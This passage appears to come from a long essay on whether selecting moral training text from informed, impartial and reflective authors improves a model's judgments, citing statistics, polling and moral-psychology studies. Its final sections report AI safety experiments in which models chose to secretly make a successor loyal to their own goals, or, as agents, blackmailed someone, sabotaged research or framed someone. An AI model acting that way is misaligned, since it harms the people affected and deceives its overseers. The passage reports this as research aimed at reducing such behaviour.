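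Reducing ignorance and bias can also move judgments further from the ideal when another error remains and the errors run in opposite directions. Suppose the interested authors are mostly brokers, so partiality raises verdicts and *b* is +4. Without a filter, the average is 8 − 2 − 1.8 + 2 = 6.2. With the good filter, it is 8 − 2 − 0.6 + 0.4 = 5.8, which is further from the ideal even though the authors are better informed and less partial. This happens because the filter removes most of the brokers' bias, which had been offsetting the shared revulsion.

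A curator could not tell from the texts alone which of these situations applied. A statistician could estimate *a* and *b* by comparing authors who differ in knowledge and partiality, and then calculate what an author with no ignorance and no partiality would say, which is 6 in the original example. But an ideal verdict of 8 with a shared error of −2 fits the data exactly as well as an ideal verdict of 6 with no shared error. Telling these apart requires evidence from outside the collection, or an argument that the shared reaction is a mistake.

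### Rare combinations and accidental patterns

The example also assumed that the curator could find plenty of texts low in both ignorance and partiality. Texts that combine several good qualities may be rare even when each quality is fairly common. If knowledge, impartiality and reflection each occur independently in 10 percent of moral texts, the share with all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. Of the 22 million moral texts that the web might contain, 22,000 would remain. The real figure could be higher, since the qualities probably go together to some extent. If half of the informed texts were impartial, and half of those were reflective, the filter would keep 2.5 percent of moral texts.

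Because good texts are rare, a grader's mistakes also do more damage. Suppose a grader recognizes 90 percent of the 22,000 good texts and wrongly passes 1 percent of the others. It would keep about 20,000 good texts and 220,000 bad ones, so more than nine in ten of the texts it kept would be bad.

A curator who runs short of text might relax the rule and keep any text with at least one of the qualities. This creates a false pattern. For example, in a set of 1,000 texts, knowledge and impartiality might be independent and each occur in 10 percent.

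| | Impartial | Not impartial |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | 10 | 90 |
| Not informed | 90 | 810 |

In the full collection, 10 percent of the informed texts are impartial, and so are 10 percent of the uninformed ones. The relaxed rule drops the 810 texts with neither quality. Among the texts that remain, only 10 percent of the 100 informed ones are impartial, while all 90 uninformed ones are. Statisticians call this collider bias. A model trained on the retained texts could learn that informed people take sides and uninformed people are fair, so it might give a partisan answer when a developer asks for a well-informed one.

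Upsampling weakens the effect but does not remove it. If the curator keeps all 1,000 texts but includes the 190 chosen ones four times each, 10 percent of the training text by informed authors is impartial, compared with 31 percent of the text by uninformed authors. Requiring a minimum total score also produces a milder version of the effect, because a text that is weak on one quality must be strong on another to pass. The sample rubric limits these trade-offs by requiring at least one point for each condition.

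### Selecting informed people or estimating informed opinion

Political scientists who study ignorant voters have faced a choice much like the curator's. Some pollsters try to isolate an informed public by asking questions so hard that many people answer "don't know", then counting only the remaining answers. *The Case for Modelled Democracy* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2022) repeats a standard objection that the people who drop out come mostly from certain demographic groups. Those who remain may be informed, but they no longer represent everyone's needs and values.

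The alternative is to keep everyone and estimate what they would think if they were informed. The two methods can give very different results. Suppose a population has two groups of equal size. In the first, whose members are comfortably off, 60 percent are well informed about kidney sales, and 80 percent of those approve. In the second, whose members are often in debt, only 20 percent are well informed, and 40 percent of those approve.

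Out of 100 people from each group, selection keeps 60 from the first and 20 from the second. Of these 80 people, 56 (48 + 8) approve, or 70 percent. Estimation assumes that the uninformed members of each group would, if informed, approve at the same rate as its informed members. Approval would then be 80 percent in the first group and 40 percent in the second, or 60 percent overall, since each group is half of the population. Selection gives the higher figure because three quarters of the people it keeps are from the comfortably off group, who are less likely ever to need to sell a kidney.

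Larry Bartels applied the second approach to American presidential elections in *Uninformed votes* (1996). Bartels compared voters with similar social characteristics but different amounts of political information, and used the differences in their votes to estimate how each person would have voted if fully informed. On average, individual votes deviated from these estimates by about ten percentage points. In *The Irrational Electorate* (Wilson Quarterly), Bartels later wrote that voters' actual choices were about halfway between fully informed votes and coin flips.

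In *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, Althaus (1998) extended the method to policy opinions and concluded that surveys often misrepresent the mix of voices in a society, because people know little about politics and knowledge is unevenly spread. Althaus's 2003 book, *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, links the method to a philosophical definition of interests. It quotes Jane Mansbridge, who describes a person's interests as the preferences they would have with perfect information, including the hindsight of having lived through each option. This definition is close to Firth's demand for full information, but it doesn't require impartiality.

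In the calculation Ahlstrom-Vij describes, researchers survey people's opinions and demographic details, and test their knowledge with factual questions, such as who holds which office. They then use a regression to estimate how the probability of holding an opinion depends on both test score and demographics. Next, they raise each person's score to the maximum, leave everything else unchanged, and calculate the new probability. The average of these probabilities is the estimate of informed opinion.

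Ahlstrom-Vij reports that Althaus found an average shift of 12.8 percentage points for individuals and 6.5 points for the public as a whole. The collective shift was smaller because people moved in different directions. Informed opinion was less conservative on social, environmental and equal-rights issues but more conservative on questions of morality, so the correction did not consistently favour one political camp. Ahlstrom-Vij also applied the method to a 2017 British survey of 2,194 people that included six knowledge questions, and the correction raised support for remaining in the European Union from 49.4 to 54.5 percent.

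The estimates depend on what the researcher holds fixed. Holding nothing fixed would give everyone the same average shift, whatever their circumstances, while holding people's attitudes fixed would prevent information from changing them. Althaus's models hold income, race, religion and party fixed, among other things. Ahlstrom-Vij argues that holding income and race fixed also preserves what people know from experience, such as what it is like to go hungry. A source filter has no comparable protection for such knowledge. But holding income and party fixed also preserves the biases that come with them. That is reasonable in politics, where voters may look after their own interests, but not for an ideal judge, who has no interests of their own to look after.

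The method also assumes that informed members of a group are a good guide to what the others would think if they were informed. They may not be, for example if people in debt read up on kidney sales mainly when they are thinking of selling. Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, compared the statistical estimates with the results of deliberative polling, in which a sample of people study an issue and discuss it before answering again. It is some reassurance that the two methods gave broadly similar pictures of informed opinion for the same respondents. Information had strong effects on individuals' opinions and mostly modest effects on the overall result. Ahlstrom-Vij is less impressed by deliberative polls, because a few days of study can't give people the habits of thought that come from long familiarity with a subject. Critics have also objected that knowledge tests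 are inherently elitist, but Ahlstrom-Vij (2024) rejects this charge in *Political Knowledge*.

A curator can use part of this method. In the two-group example, counting each retained text from the indebted group three times would bring the average back to 60 percent. This is hard to do with web pages because most contain little information about their authors, whereas a survey records who each respondent is. The correction also fails when the collection contains no informed authors from one of the groups. If informed members of both groups make the same mistake, selection and estimation will both reproduce it.

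### Can a model surpass its sources?

So far the average verdict of the retained texts has stood in for the model's judgment. A model might do better than that average, and perhaps better than anyone who wrote the texts. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, showed that this can happen in chess. They trained small models, with 50 million parameters, to predict the next move in records of games from the website Lichess, without giving them a board or the rules. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The researchers then rated each model by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

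The results depended on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model prefers its most likely move. At a temperature of 1, a model picks each move about as often as its sources would, and near 0 it almost always picks the most likely one. At 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500, but the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass its sources.

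Zhang and colleagues also proved that, in their basic setting, exact imitation can never beat the best expert. If three players find the best move 50, 60 and 70 percent of the time and the model copies each of them equally often, it finds the best move 60 percent of the time. Low temperature changes this by turning imitation into a majority vote. When 30 percent of players find the best move in a position and the other 70 percent spread their errors evenly over ten bad ones, each bad move gets only 7 percent, so a model that always picks the most likely move picks the best one.

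The vote works only because the errors are scattered. If 30 percent of the players choose correctly but 40 percent fall for the same trap, the model at low temperature makes that mistake every time, and its error rate rises from 70 percent to 100 percent. Moral verdicts are especially vulnerable because many moral questions, such as whether kidney sales should be legal, have only two direct answers. Everyone who is wrong gives the same answer, whatever their reasons, so the vote succeeds only if more than half of all respondents are right.

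A lack of diversity also seems to explain why the third chess model gained nothing. Zhang and colleagues found that play in common positions varied less in the games with higher rating limits. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. A source filter could similarly remove bad authors whose errors would have cancelled out, and leave good authors who agree with one another, even in their mistakes.

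These experiments date from 2024 and isolate one mechanism in models trained only to imitate. Zhang and colleagues cautioned that removing errors is not evidence of new ideas. Chess programs had surpassed people long before by other means. AlphaZero, notably, improved by playing against itself and learning from who won. Moral questions have no comparable outcome to learn from. A model can check its beliefs about donors' health against later medical records, but no later result will show whether it was right to think the law should forbid the sale.

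Later work found more ways for a model to surpass its sources. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a large set of connected facts about fictional people and places, so models could learn them only from the paragraphs that simulated experts wrote. In the first experiment, each expert knew 20 percent of the facts and made random errors about the rest. A model trained on paragraphs by 100 such experts answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly at a temperature of zero, through the same kind of vote as in chess.

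Abreu and colleagues accept that real people often share misconceptions, which defeats a vote. A model can still do well if the people who know a subject write about it more than the people who don't. For two experts A and B, they proved that the model can beat both only if

*E*[(*r*A − *r*B)(*g*A − *g*B)] > 0,

where *r* is how well each expert answers a question, *g* is the probability that a text on that question comes from that expert, and *E* is the average over all questions. In other words, whoever answers a question better should tend to be the one who writes more about it. In simulations that met this condition strongly enough, with many experts, accuracy was nearly perfect even though each expert knew only 1 or 10 percent of the facts.

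This result gives the filter its best support in this line of research, but moral writing on the web may not meet the condition. The broker has a reason to post about kidney sales every week, while a nurse who has looked after donors for twenty years may never write about them. A source filter can increase the share of text on each question that comes from better judges, but it can't supply the nurse's missing testimony, and it doesn't help if every author on the subject is mistaken.

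Abreu and colleagues also tested questions that no single expert could answer, because they required combining facts known to different experts. Of their experiments, this one comes closest to the ideal judge's full information. One author may know how donors fare, another how debt affects people's choices, and perhaps nobody knows both. On this harder task, a model with a billion parameters reached 34 percent accuracy, compared with 20 percent for simple guessing strategies. Letting it write out its intermediate steps raised its accuracy to over 60 percent. The models were small by current standards and had to join two facts, not weigh them, so the experiment doesn't show how well a large model would combine moral considerations from many authors.

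### Why averaging leaves shared errors

The difference between scattered and shared errors has a simple mathematical form. Suppose that *n* authors each make errors of typical size *σ*, and that the correlation between any two authors' errors is *ρ*. A correlation of 0 means that one author's error gives no hint of another's, and 1 means that they err together perfectly. The variance of their average error, which measures its typical size squared, is

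*σ*² × (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*).

As *n* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the first does not change. With *ρ* = 0, averaging 100 authors cuts the variance to a hundredth. With *ρ* = 0.5, the variance falls only to about half, and a million authors would barely reduce it further. Averaging *n* correlated authors reduces the variance only as much as averaging *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones.

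Language models' errors can be highly correlated. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models estimated numerical quantities, and the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.591. By the formula above, averaging 30 answers was equivalent to averaging about 1.65 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At those levels, averaging 30 people's forecasts is equivalent to averaging between about three and eight independent ones.

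Forecasting errors differ from moral errors, and nobody has measured how strongly errors correlate across essays on kidney sales, because that would require knowing the right answers. The correlation could well be higher than in forecasting when people absorb their moral beliefs from the same upbringing or period, which is one reason to look at models trained only on old books. The findings about language models apply more directly to a curator who uses several of them to grade texts. If the graders make the same mistakes, adding more graders makes the scores look more reliable but doesn't make them much more accurate.

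Better sources do not necessarily have more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree with one another when both were wrong. Similarly, in the worked example, shared error makes up about a third of the gap between the average verdict and the ideal before filtering (2 of 5.8 points) and two thirds after good filtering (2 of 3 points). Selection removes errors that vary from author to author, so a larger share of the remaining error is common to all of them. Agreement among the retained authors is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

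A majority can also outvote a correct answer that the collection contains. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the best single model was right on 90.5 percent, and a majority vote among all 15 on only 84.3 percent. A filtered moral collection might likewise include a few authors who recognize an error that the others share. Training on it would expose the model to their arguments, but the model would still repeat the error if it followed the most common verdict.

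## Do informed, impartial and reflective people judge differently?

A source filter can help only if knowledge, impartiality and reflection affect people's verdicts. If well-informed people judged kidney sales the same way everyone else does, selecting their texts would improve the reasons in the training data but not change the verdicts. Researchers have tested the three conditions separately, mostly by changing the circumstances in which people judge, and their effects differ a good deal.

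### Information

Bartels and Althaus estimated what people would think if they knew more, whereas deliberative polls give people the information and then ask them. In September 2019 the political scientist James Fishkin and colleagues brought 523 American voters to Texas for a long weekend called America in One Room. The voters read balanced briefing papers, discussed them in small moderated groups and questioned experts from both sides. After the event, Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return to their home countries before applying to live in the United States legally had fallen from about 79 percent to about 40 percent.

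That is a very large change on an issue where values matter as much as facts. But besides learning facts, the voters spent days with people from the other party, some of whom may have had immigrant families, and the voters may have softened their answers out of courtesy. Text can give a model the briefing papers and the arguments, but not the experience of spending time with those people.

Other researchers have varied the information inside a single moral dilemma. Psychonomic Society's *When more information leads to greater willingness to sacrifice* describes an experiment with versions of the trolley problem. Some people read the conventional wording, which states only part of what would happen, and others read a version that spelled out all the consequences of every option. The odds of choosing to sacrifice one person to save five were nearly 20 times larger with the full version. (Odds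 exaggerate differences between percentages. A rise from 33 to 91 percent would be a twentyfold increase in odds.)

People in that experiment saw the consequences stated when they chose, but they learned nothing new about the world. An author who knows that patients die waiting for a kidney can still write an essay on kidney sales that describes a donor's surgery in detail and never mentions those deaths. If stating the consequences makes this much difference, a filter should give more weight to which facts a text includes than to how much its author knows.

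### Impartiality

To make people impartial, experimenters usually borrow the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance". Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing what position they would have in it, so they would have no reason to favour one party.

*Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants. One used the footbridge version of the trolley problem, where the only way to save five people is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Some participants first imagined that they had an equal chance of being any of the six people, and said what they would want for themselves. They would have a five in six chance of survival if the man was pushed, and a one in six chance if he wasn't. When they then judged the ordinary version, they were more likely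 to approve of pushing than participants who hadn't done the exercise. Huang and colleagues found similar shifts in a medical dilemma, in a real choice between a more and a less effective charity, and in a question about how self-driving cars should behave.

The exercise involves arithmetic and taking other people's perspectives as well as impartiality. In one experiment designed to separate these, 735 participants considered a car that could save nine pedestrians by killing its passenger. One group imagined having a one in ten chance of being the passenger, which is impartial because ten people are involved. The other group imagined a nine in ten chance. Both groups did the same kind of reasoning, but the impartial group was more willing to sacrifice the passenger.

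During a peak of the Covid-19 pandemic, the team asked Americans about a hospital with one ventilator left. A 65-year-old had arrived just before a 25-year-old, and whoever got the ventilator would live to 80. In the first study, with 414 participants after exclusions, 66 percent of those who had done the exercise found it acceptable to give the ventilator to the younger patient, compared with 53 percent of the others. In a replication with 1,256 participants, the figures were 61 and 53 percent. More people failed the comprehension questions in the group that did the exercise, so excluding them could have distorted the comparison, but including everyone gave nearly the same result.

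The overall shift was a modest eight points, but the effect was much larger among people with something at stake. Among participants aged 60 or over, 33 percent favoured the younger patient without the exercise and 62 percent did with it. The reported odds ratios imply little change among participants aged 18 to 30, from roughly 65 percent to roughly 61 percent. The difference between the age groups disappeared, although only 110 participants were 60 or over.

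Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, applied the veil to a choice of principles for an AI assistant. They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies and analysed data from 2,101. Participants harvested trees for money in groups of four, where some fields had far more trees than others. Each participant chose whether the assistant should help whoever was worst off or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those who already had the best fields. Some chose before they knew which field they would get, and the rest chose afterwards.

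In four of the five studies, people behind the veil were more likely to choose the principle that helped the worst off. The odds ratio was 9.3 in the small first study and 2.6 and 2.2 in the two largest. With a ratio of 2.6, if half of the people who knew their position chose that principle, 72 percent of those behind the veil would choose it. The effect was not statistically significant in the fifth study, which showed the principles as bar charts labelled "Principle A" and "Principle B" without a written description. Weidinger and colleagues take this as a sign that the veil works partly by getting people to reason in moral language.

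The researchers also tested whether the choices lasted. After the harvest, participants learned that they would have a new position and chose again. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the worst off had benefited from that choice but would now lose by it. Among them, 66 percent of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept to their principle, compared with 30 percent of the others. The veil did not make people more likely to stand by a choice of the largest total harvest. Among those who had made that choice and would now lose by it, 29 percent of the veil group and 33 percent of the others kept to it.

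The two research teams' results appear to conflict. In one set of experiments, impartiality led people towards the greatest total benefit, while in the other it led them towards helping the worst off at the expense of the total. Economists and philosophers have disagreed for decades about what impartial people would choose. John Harsanyi predicted that people behind the veil of ignorance would maximize the total, and John Rawls predicted that they would protect the worst off.

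The experiments conflict less than the theories do, because many of the dilemmas don't require a choice between the two principles. In the ventilator case, the 25-year-old stands to lose the most years and would also have the shorter life, so both principles favour the same patient. On the footbridge, everyone who dies is equally badly off, so concern for the worst off gives no reason to prefer five deaths to one. Only the harvest game set the two principles against each other, using small sums of money and no third option. Neither result shows what impartial people think about kidney sales, because a legal market might save the most lives and also put the surgical risks on the poorest people.

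### Reflection

The evidence on reflection is weaker. Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, had people solve the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers, before judging moral dilemmas. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think of ten. Solving the puzzles first made people more utilitarian, meaning they more often chose whatever produced the best overall outcome.

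This finding has not held up well. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists two failed attempts to repeat the study, published in 2018 and 2023. In the 2023 attempt, people who saw the puzzles first were no more utilitarian than the other participants. A separate series of five experiments used distraction, time pressure and prompts to reflect, and did find the predicted pattern in judgments of acts that offend people without harming anyone. The effect may therefore depend on the moral question.

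Some newer evidence suggests the opposite. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports that having people think about the reasons for their choices made them more sensitive to moral norms, such as rules against killing, but did not change their sensitivity to consequences.

A much larger experiment fits this result. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman surveyed 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged two trolley cases. In one, the agent diverts a runaway boxcar with a switch. In the other, the agent stops the boxcar by pushing a person into its path or by dropping one through a trapdoor. Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing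 the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. Their median time on the first case was 98 seconds, compared with 49 for the rest.

Of the people instructed to reflect, 39 percent gave the two cases the same moral rating, compared with 54 percent of those who didn't get the instructions. Those who reflected judged pushing and dropping more harshly, but their view of the switch stayed about the same. Reflection therefore moved them away from the utilitarian answer, whereas Paxton and colleagues had found that it moved people toward it.

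In *On Second Thought*, Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021) tried four ways to make people more reflective: a forced delay of 40 to 60 seconds, double pay for a "right" answer, a warning that they would have to justify their answer, and a mathematical puzzle. Across five experiments with more than 1,800 people, they compared 18 such conditions with ordinary ones and reported a difference in only two. In those two, both from the same experiment, people moved further from the answer most philosophers accept. For one of them, the warning, the difference was not statistically significant when compared with the ordinary condition alone (p = 0.15). People who answered slowly, or who said they enjoyed analytic thinking, generally judged like everyone else.

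None of these cases involved a moral question. One was about whether a woman knows the time if she reads it from a stopped clock that happens to be right, and another was about whom a name refers to. They are evidence that a short pause generally changes people's judgments little, but the larger experiment by Schwitzgebel and Cushman shows that moral judgments can be an exception.

Kneer and colleagues also distinguish "thin" reflection, which is only attention and effort, from thicker kinds, such as a long conversation in which someone varies the examples and draws out what an answer implies. They and everyone else in this line of work tested only the thin kind, so the experiments give a curator little reason to reward a slow, careful manner. Writing an essay that answers its critics takes weeks and is closer to the thick kind. The sample rubric gives points for answering objections, but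 the experiments leave open whether doing so changes people's minds.

### Expertise

Professional philosophers spend years on this kind of reflection. If it makes moral judgment more reliable, irrelevant factors should at least affect them less than other people. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested this by changing the order of the cases. Among philosophers who read the pushing case before the switch case, 73 percent rated the two as equivalent, compared with 54 percent of those who read the switch case first. Non-philosophers showed effects of similar size.

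The order also seemed to affect which principles the philosophers endorsed, but this result did not replicate. Later in the original survey, they considered the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. Of those who had read the switch case first, 62 percent endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 percent of the others. In the 2015 survey, the figures were 59 and 62 percent, a difference that chance could easily explain.

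The effect on individual cases did replicate, and no kind of expertise reduced it. Among professors who specialized in ethics, 26 percent rated the cases as equivalent in one order and 56 percent in the other. Philosophers who already knew the trolley problem were just as susceptible, as were those who said they had held a stable opinion on it. Telling people to think about different versions of each case did not eliminate the effect either.

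Wording affected judgments even more than order did. Participants chose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 800 people. One would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one in four chance of saving everyone. When Schwitzgebel and Cushman described the outcomes as people "saved", 32 percent of philosophers chose the gamble, compared with 79 percent when the same outcomes were described as people who would "die". The change in wording shifted philosophers' choices by 47 percentage points and other academics' by 40, a difference small enough to be chance.

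In defence of expertise, the philosopher Regina Rini finds it odd that experts would work out a new answer to a case they have taught for years, when they could simply remember their old one. On this view, the people who are swayed may be those who never settled on an opinion, and they do no harm as long as they don't build theories on their reactions. The 2015 survey asked about stable opinions to test this idea. Rini responded that professionals may not like to admit in a questionnaire that their views are unstable. This is a fair point, but it also makes the defence hard to test.

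Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood point out that reading one case can teach a person something relevant to the next, so a change of mind need not be irrational. They add that order also affects eyesight, which people still rely on. The strength of this defense depends on the size of the effect, and a shift of 20 or 30 points is large. Horne and Livengood also doubt that a survey has a lasting effect on what philosophers believe. Schwitzgebel agrees but sees this as part of the problem, since the same person might give different answers from one week to the next.

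*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2021) reports a broader test of five framing effects. Ethicists were clearly affected by one, the "saved" or "die" wording. Laypeople were affected by that one and by a second, in which a man can divert a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman, and the question mentions either the swimmers' rescue or the fisherman's death. This suggests a small advantage for ethicists, but the evidence is weak. The second effect on laypeople would no longer be significant after a correction for testing five effects at once, and the overall difference between the groups was not significant either.

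These results are a reason not to use credentials as a proxy for good judgment when filtering sources. They cast less doubt on the texts that philosophers write, because a published argument, unlike a one-minute survey answer, has usually been through drafts and faced critics who describe the case differently. The effects of first impressions may also partly cancel in a large collection if some authors first met the kidney question through a patient who died waiting and others through a seller who fell ill. That would not happen if nearly all of the careful writing presented the issue in the same way.

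### Would qualified judges agree?

Under Firth's definition, an act is wrong only if every ideal observer would disapprove of it. If some ideal observers would disapprove of kidney sales and others would approve, the sales would be neither wrong nor right. Firth expected ideal observers to react alike, because his definition removes the differences in factual beliefs, interests and passions that usually divide people.

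In a 1955 reply to Firth, Brandt doubted that ideal observers would all react the same way. Firth's ideal observer is otherwise a normal human being, and normal human beings differ in temperament and upbringing. Two observers could know all the same facts, have no stake in the matter, and still react differently because they learned as children to care about different things.

Brandt had some evidence for this from fieldwork among the Hopi, a Native American people in Arizona. *Ethical Theory* describes how Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds soon died. Adults did not object. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain why they reacted differently from him, such as a belief that birds feel no pain or are rewarded after death, but he did not find one. The Hopi seemed to disagree with him about whether this treatment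 mattered, even while agreeing about what happened to the birds.

A defender of Firth can reply that neither side came close to being an ideal observer. Firth's observer would picture the bird's suffering vividly, and perhaps anyone who did so would object. Brandt's evidence cannot rule this out, and neither could any other evidence about real people. But a filter can choose only among real people.

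The trolley surveys come closer than fieldwork to testing whether real people agree when they are informed, impartial and reflective. Every participant gets all the relevant facts and knows no one on the track. In the 2015 survey, half of the participants were also told to reflect, and many participants had doctorates in philosophy, but they still disagreed. Of those who reflected, 61 percent saw a moral difference between the two cases and 39 percent did not. About 60 percent of the philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect. These percentages depend partly on order and wording, so some of the disagreement is noise, but it's hard to believe that all of it is.

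People are more likely to agree when becoming informed, impartial or reflective removes the source of their disagreement. Older and younger participants disagreed about the ventilator partly because of their own interests, and the veil brought their judgments closer together. The Republicans in Texas moved towards the Democrats' position on immigration after both groups had heard the same evidence. Better information would probably resolve only part of the disagreement about kidney sales, since it could settle how often donors fall ill but not whether selling an organ is morally acceptable.

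If the writers who pass a filter are divided, the curator has to keep the division or choose a side. Suppose that 60 percent of the retained essays oppose kidney sales and 40 percent support them. Keeping the division means training on both and teaching the model to explain that careful people disagree, and why. That is honest, but it gives less guidance than a user may want, and the 60 percent may reflect who happens to write essays. The curator can also choose a side by accident, since a model trained on this data and sampled at a low temperature would oppose kidney sales every time.

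To choose deliberately, the curator needs another criterion, such as compassion, and a reason for using it that doesn't depend on which side it favours. Otherwise the filter selects sources by the moral conclusions they reach.

### Changing, converging and improving

Becoming more informed, impartial or reflective can change people's verdicts without bringing them into agreement, and even when they do agree, their verdicts may be no better than before. Suppose ten authors write about kidney sales, five on each side, and then read the same follow-up studies of donors. If three supporters and three opponents change their minds, six verdicts have changed but the authors are still divided five to five. If all ten end up opposed, they agree, but possibly because they share the same error.

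Experiments can directly measure whether people's verdicts change and whether they agree. It is harder to establish whether a verdict has improved, because that seems to require knowing the right answer. In *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue that their results support consequentialism, the view that the best act is the one with the best consequences. Impartiality is a good quality in a judge, and impartial people move towards the answer that saves more lives, so that answer gains some credibility. But someone who thinks that pushing the man off the footbridge violates his rights can object that the exercise asks people which gamble they would prefer for themselves. That question makes them impartial, but it also directs their attention to the chances of survival and away from rights. The harvest game also casts doubt on the argument,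 because impartial people in that game gave up a larger total to help the worst off.

A more modest test doesn't require knowing the right answer. The best response to the disease can't depend on whether the question says that 200 of 600 people will be saved or that 400 will die. A condition that narrowed the gap between people's answers to the two wordings would have removed an error, and people who disagree about the right answer could accept that. Reflection didn't narrow the gap when Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested it. The veil passed a similar test by removing the influence of the participants' own ages, which are no reason to prefer either patient.

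A curator could test a filter in the same way, using texts about kidney sales whose authors have disclosed what they stand to gain or lose. If the authors' verdicts follow their interests less closely in the texts that pass the filter than in the texts that fail, the filter has reduced a bias. The curator can find this out without deciding whether kidney sales are wrong.

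## Do models change their moral judgments when their sources change?

People's moral judgments sometimes change when they learn more about a case or no longer have a stake in it. A source filter also depends on the assumption that a language model's judgments will change when more of its training text comes from informed or impartial people. No published study appears to have tested this directly, so the available evidence is indirect. Researchers have trained models on stories about well-behaved AI systems, on ecological research and on nineteenth-century books, but apparently never on moral texts selected for their authors' knowledge, impartiality or reflection.

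### Adding good examples and removing bad ones

In the most closely controlled experiment, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the texts about AI. One model got ordinary web text. Another got web text with most discussion of AI removed by a blocklist. Two more got ordinary web text plus synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, about an AI system in a high-stakes situation. The AI behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

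The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions in each of 4,174 scenarios. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
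|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI conduct added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI conduct added | 9% | 6% |

The synthetic documents covered the same situations as the questions in the first column, with an average of more than 2,800 good examples per question, which comes close to teaching to the test. But the researchers wrote no documents for the 1,503 held-out questions, so the fall from 40 to 6 percent on those questions cannot come from memorized answers. The held-out questions still had the same two-option format and covered similar risks.

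Adding good examples had a much larger effect than removing the existing discussion. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model had seen almost no examples of AI systems making high-stakes decisions, so it had little to guide it when it faced one. The added documents often described an AI considering the harmful option and rejecting it, with reasons. Combining filtering with good examples gave about the same result as good examples alone.

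This is weaker evidence against dropping texts than it seems, because the blocklist removed sensible discussions of AI along with alarming ones. A similar blocklist for kidney sales would delete every text on the subject, including careful essays that a source filter would keep. Nobody has compared removing only the poor texts with adding good ones.

The texts were also about how AI systems behave, not about morality in general. A model that has read many stories in which AI assistants act honestly can continue that pattern when a prompt casts it as an AI assistant. An essay on kidney sales offers no such pattern, because it is written by a person and is about medicine and money. It could affect the assistant's verdict only if the model applied the human author's judgment when answering as the assistant. Tice and colleagues also sorted their synthetic documents by how the AI behaved, which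 is closer to filtering by verdict than by source.

### Correct behaviour and the reasons for it

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has compared training on good behaviour with training on good behaviour plus the reasons for it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used three tests in which a model acting as an agent in a fictional organization could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22 percent of cases on average.

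The team first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios, keeping only those in which the assistant resisted the temptation. The rate fell only to 15 percent. Next they generated new responses with extra instructions, which they deleted before training. They asked the assistant, for example, to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to acknowledge uncertainty. The assistant again behaved well in every transcript they kept, but it more often explained its ethical reasons. With the best set of instructions, the rate fell to about 3 percent. A partial repeat with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset gave similar results, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

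This is the best available evidence that a text's reasoning matters as well as its conclusion, because the two datasets contained the same verdict on each case. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The extra instructions also included praise for honesty, transparency and deference to human decisions, so the two sets of transcripts probably differed in the values they expressed as well as in how careful their reasoning was.

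The most efficient dataset resembled the tests less. In it, a user asks the assistant for advice on an ethical problem, such as how to arbitrate a copyright dispute over AI-generated work. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of the scenarios that resembled the tests. Anthropic's introduction gives the resulting rate as zero, while its later comparisons imply about 1 percent. The most important step in making the dataset was the last one, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave. Without that step, the rate was 19 percent.

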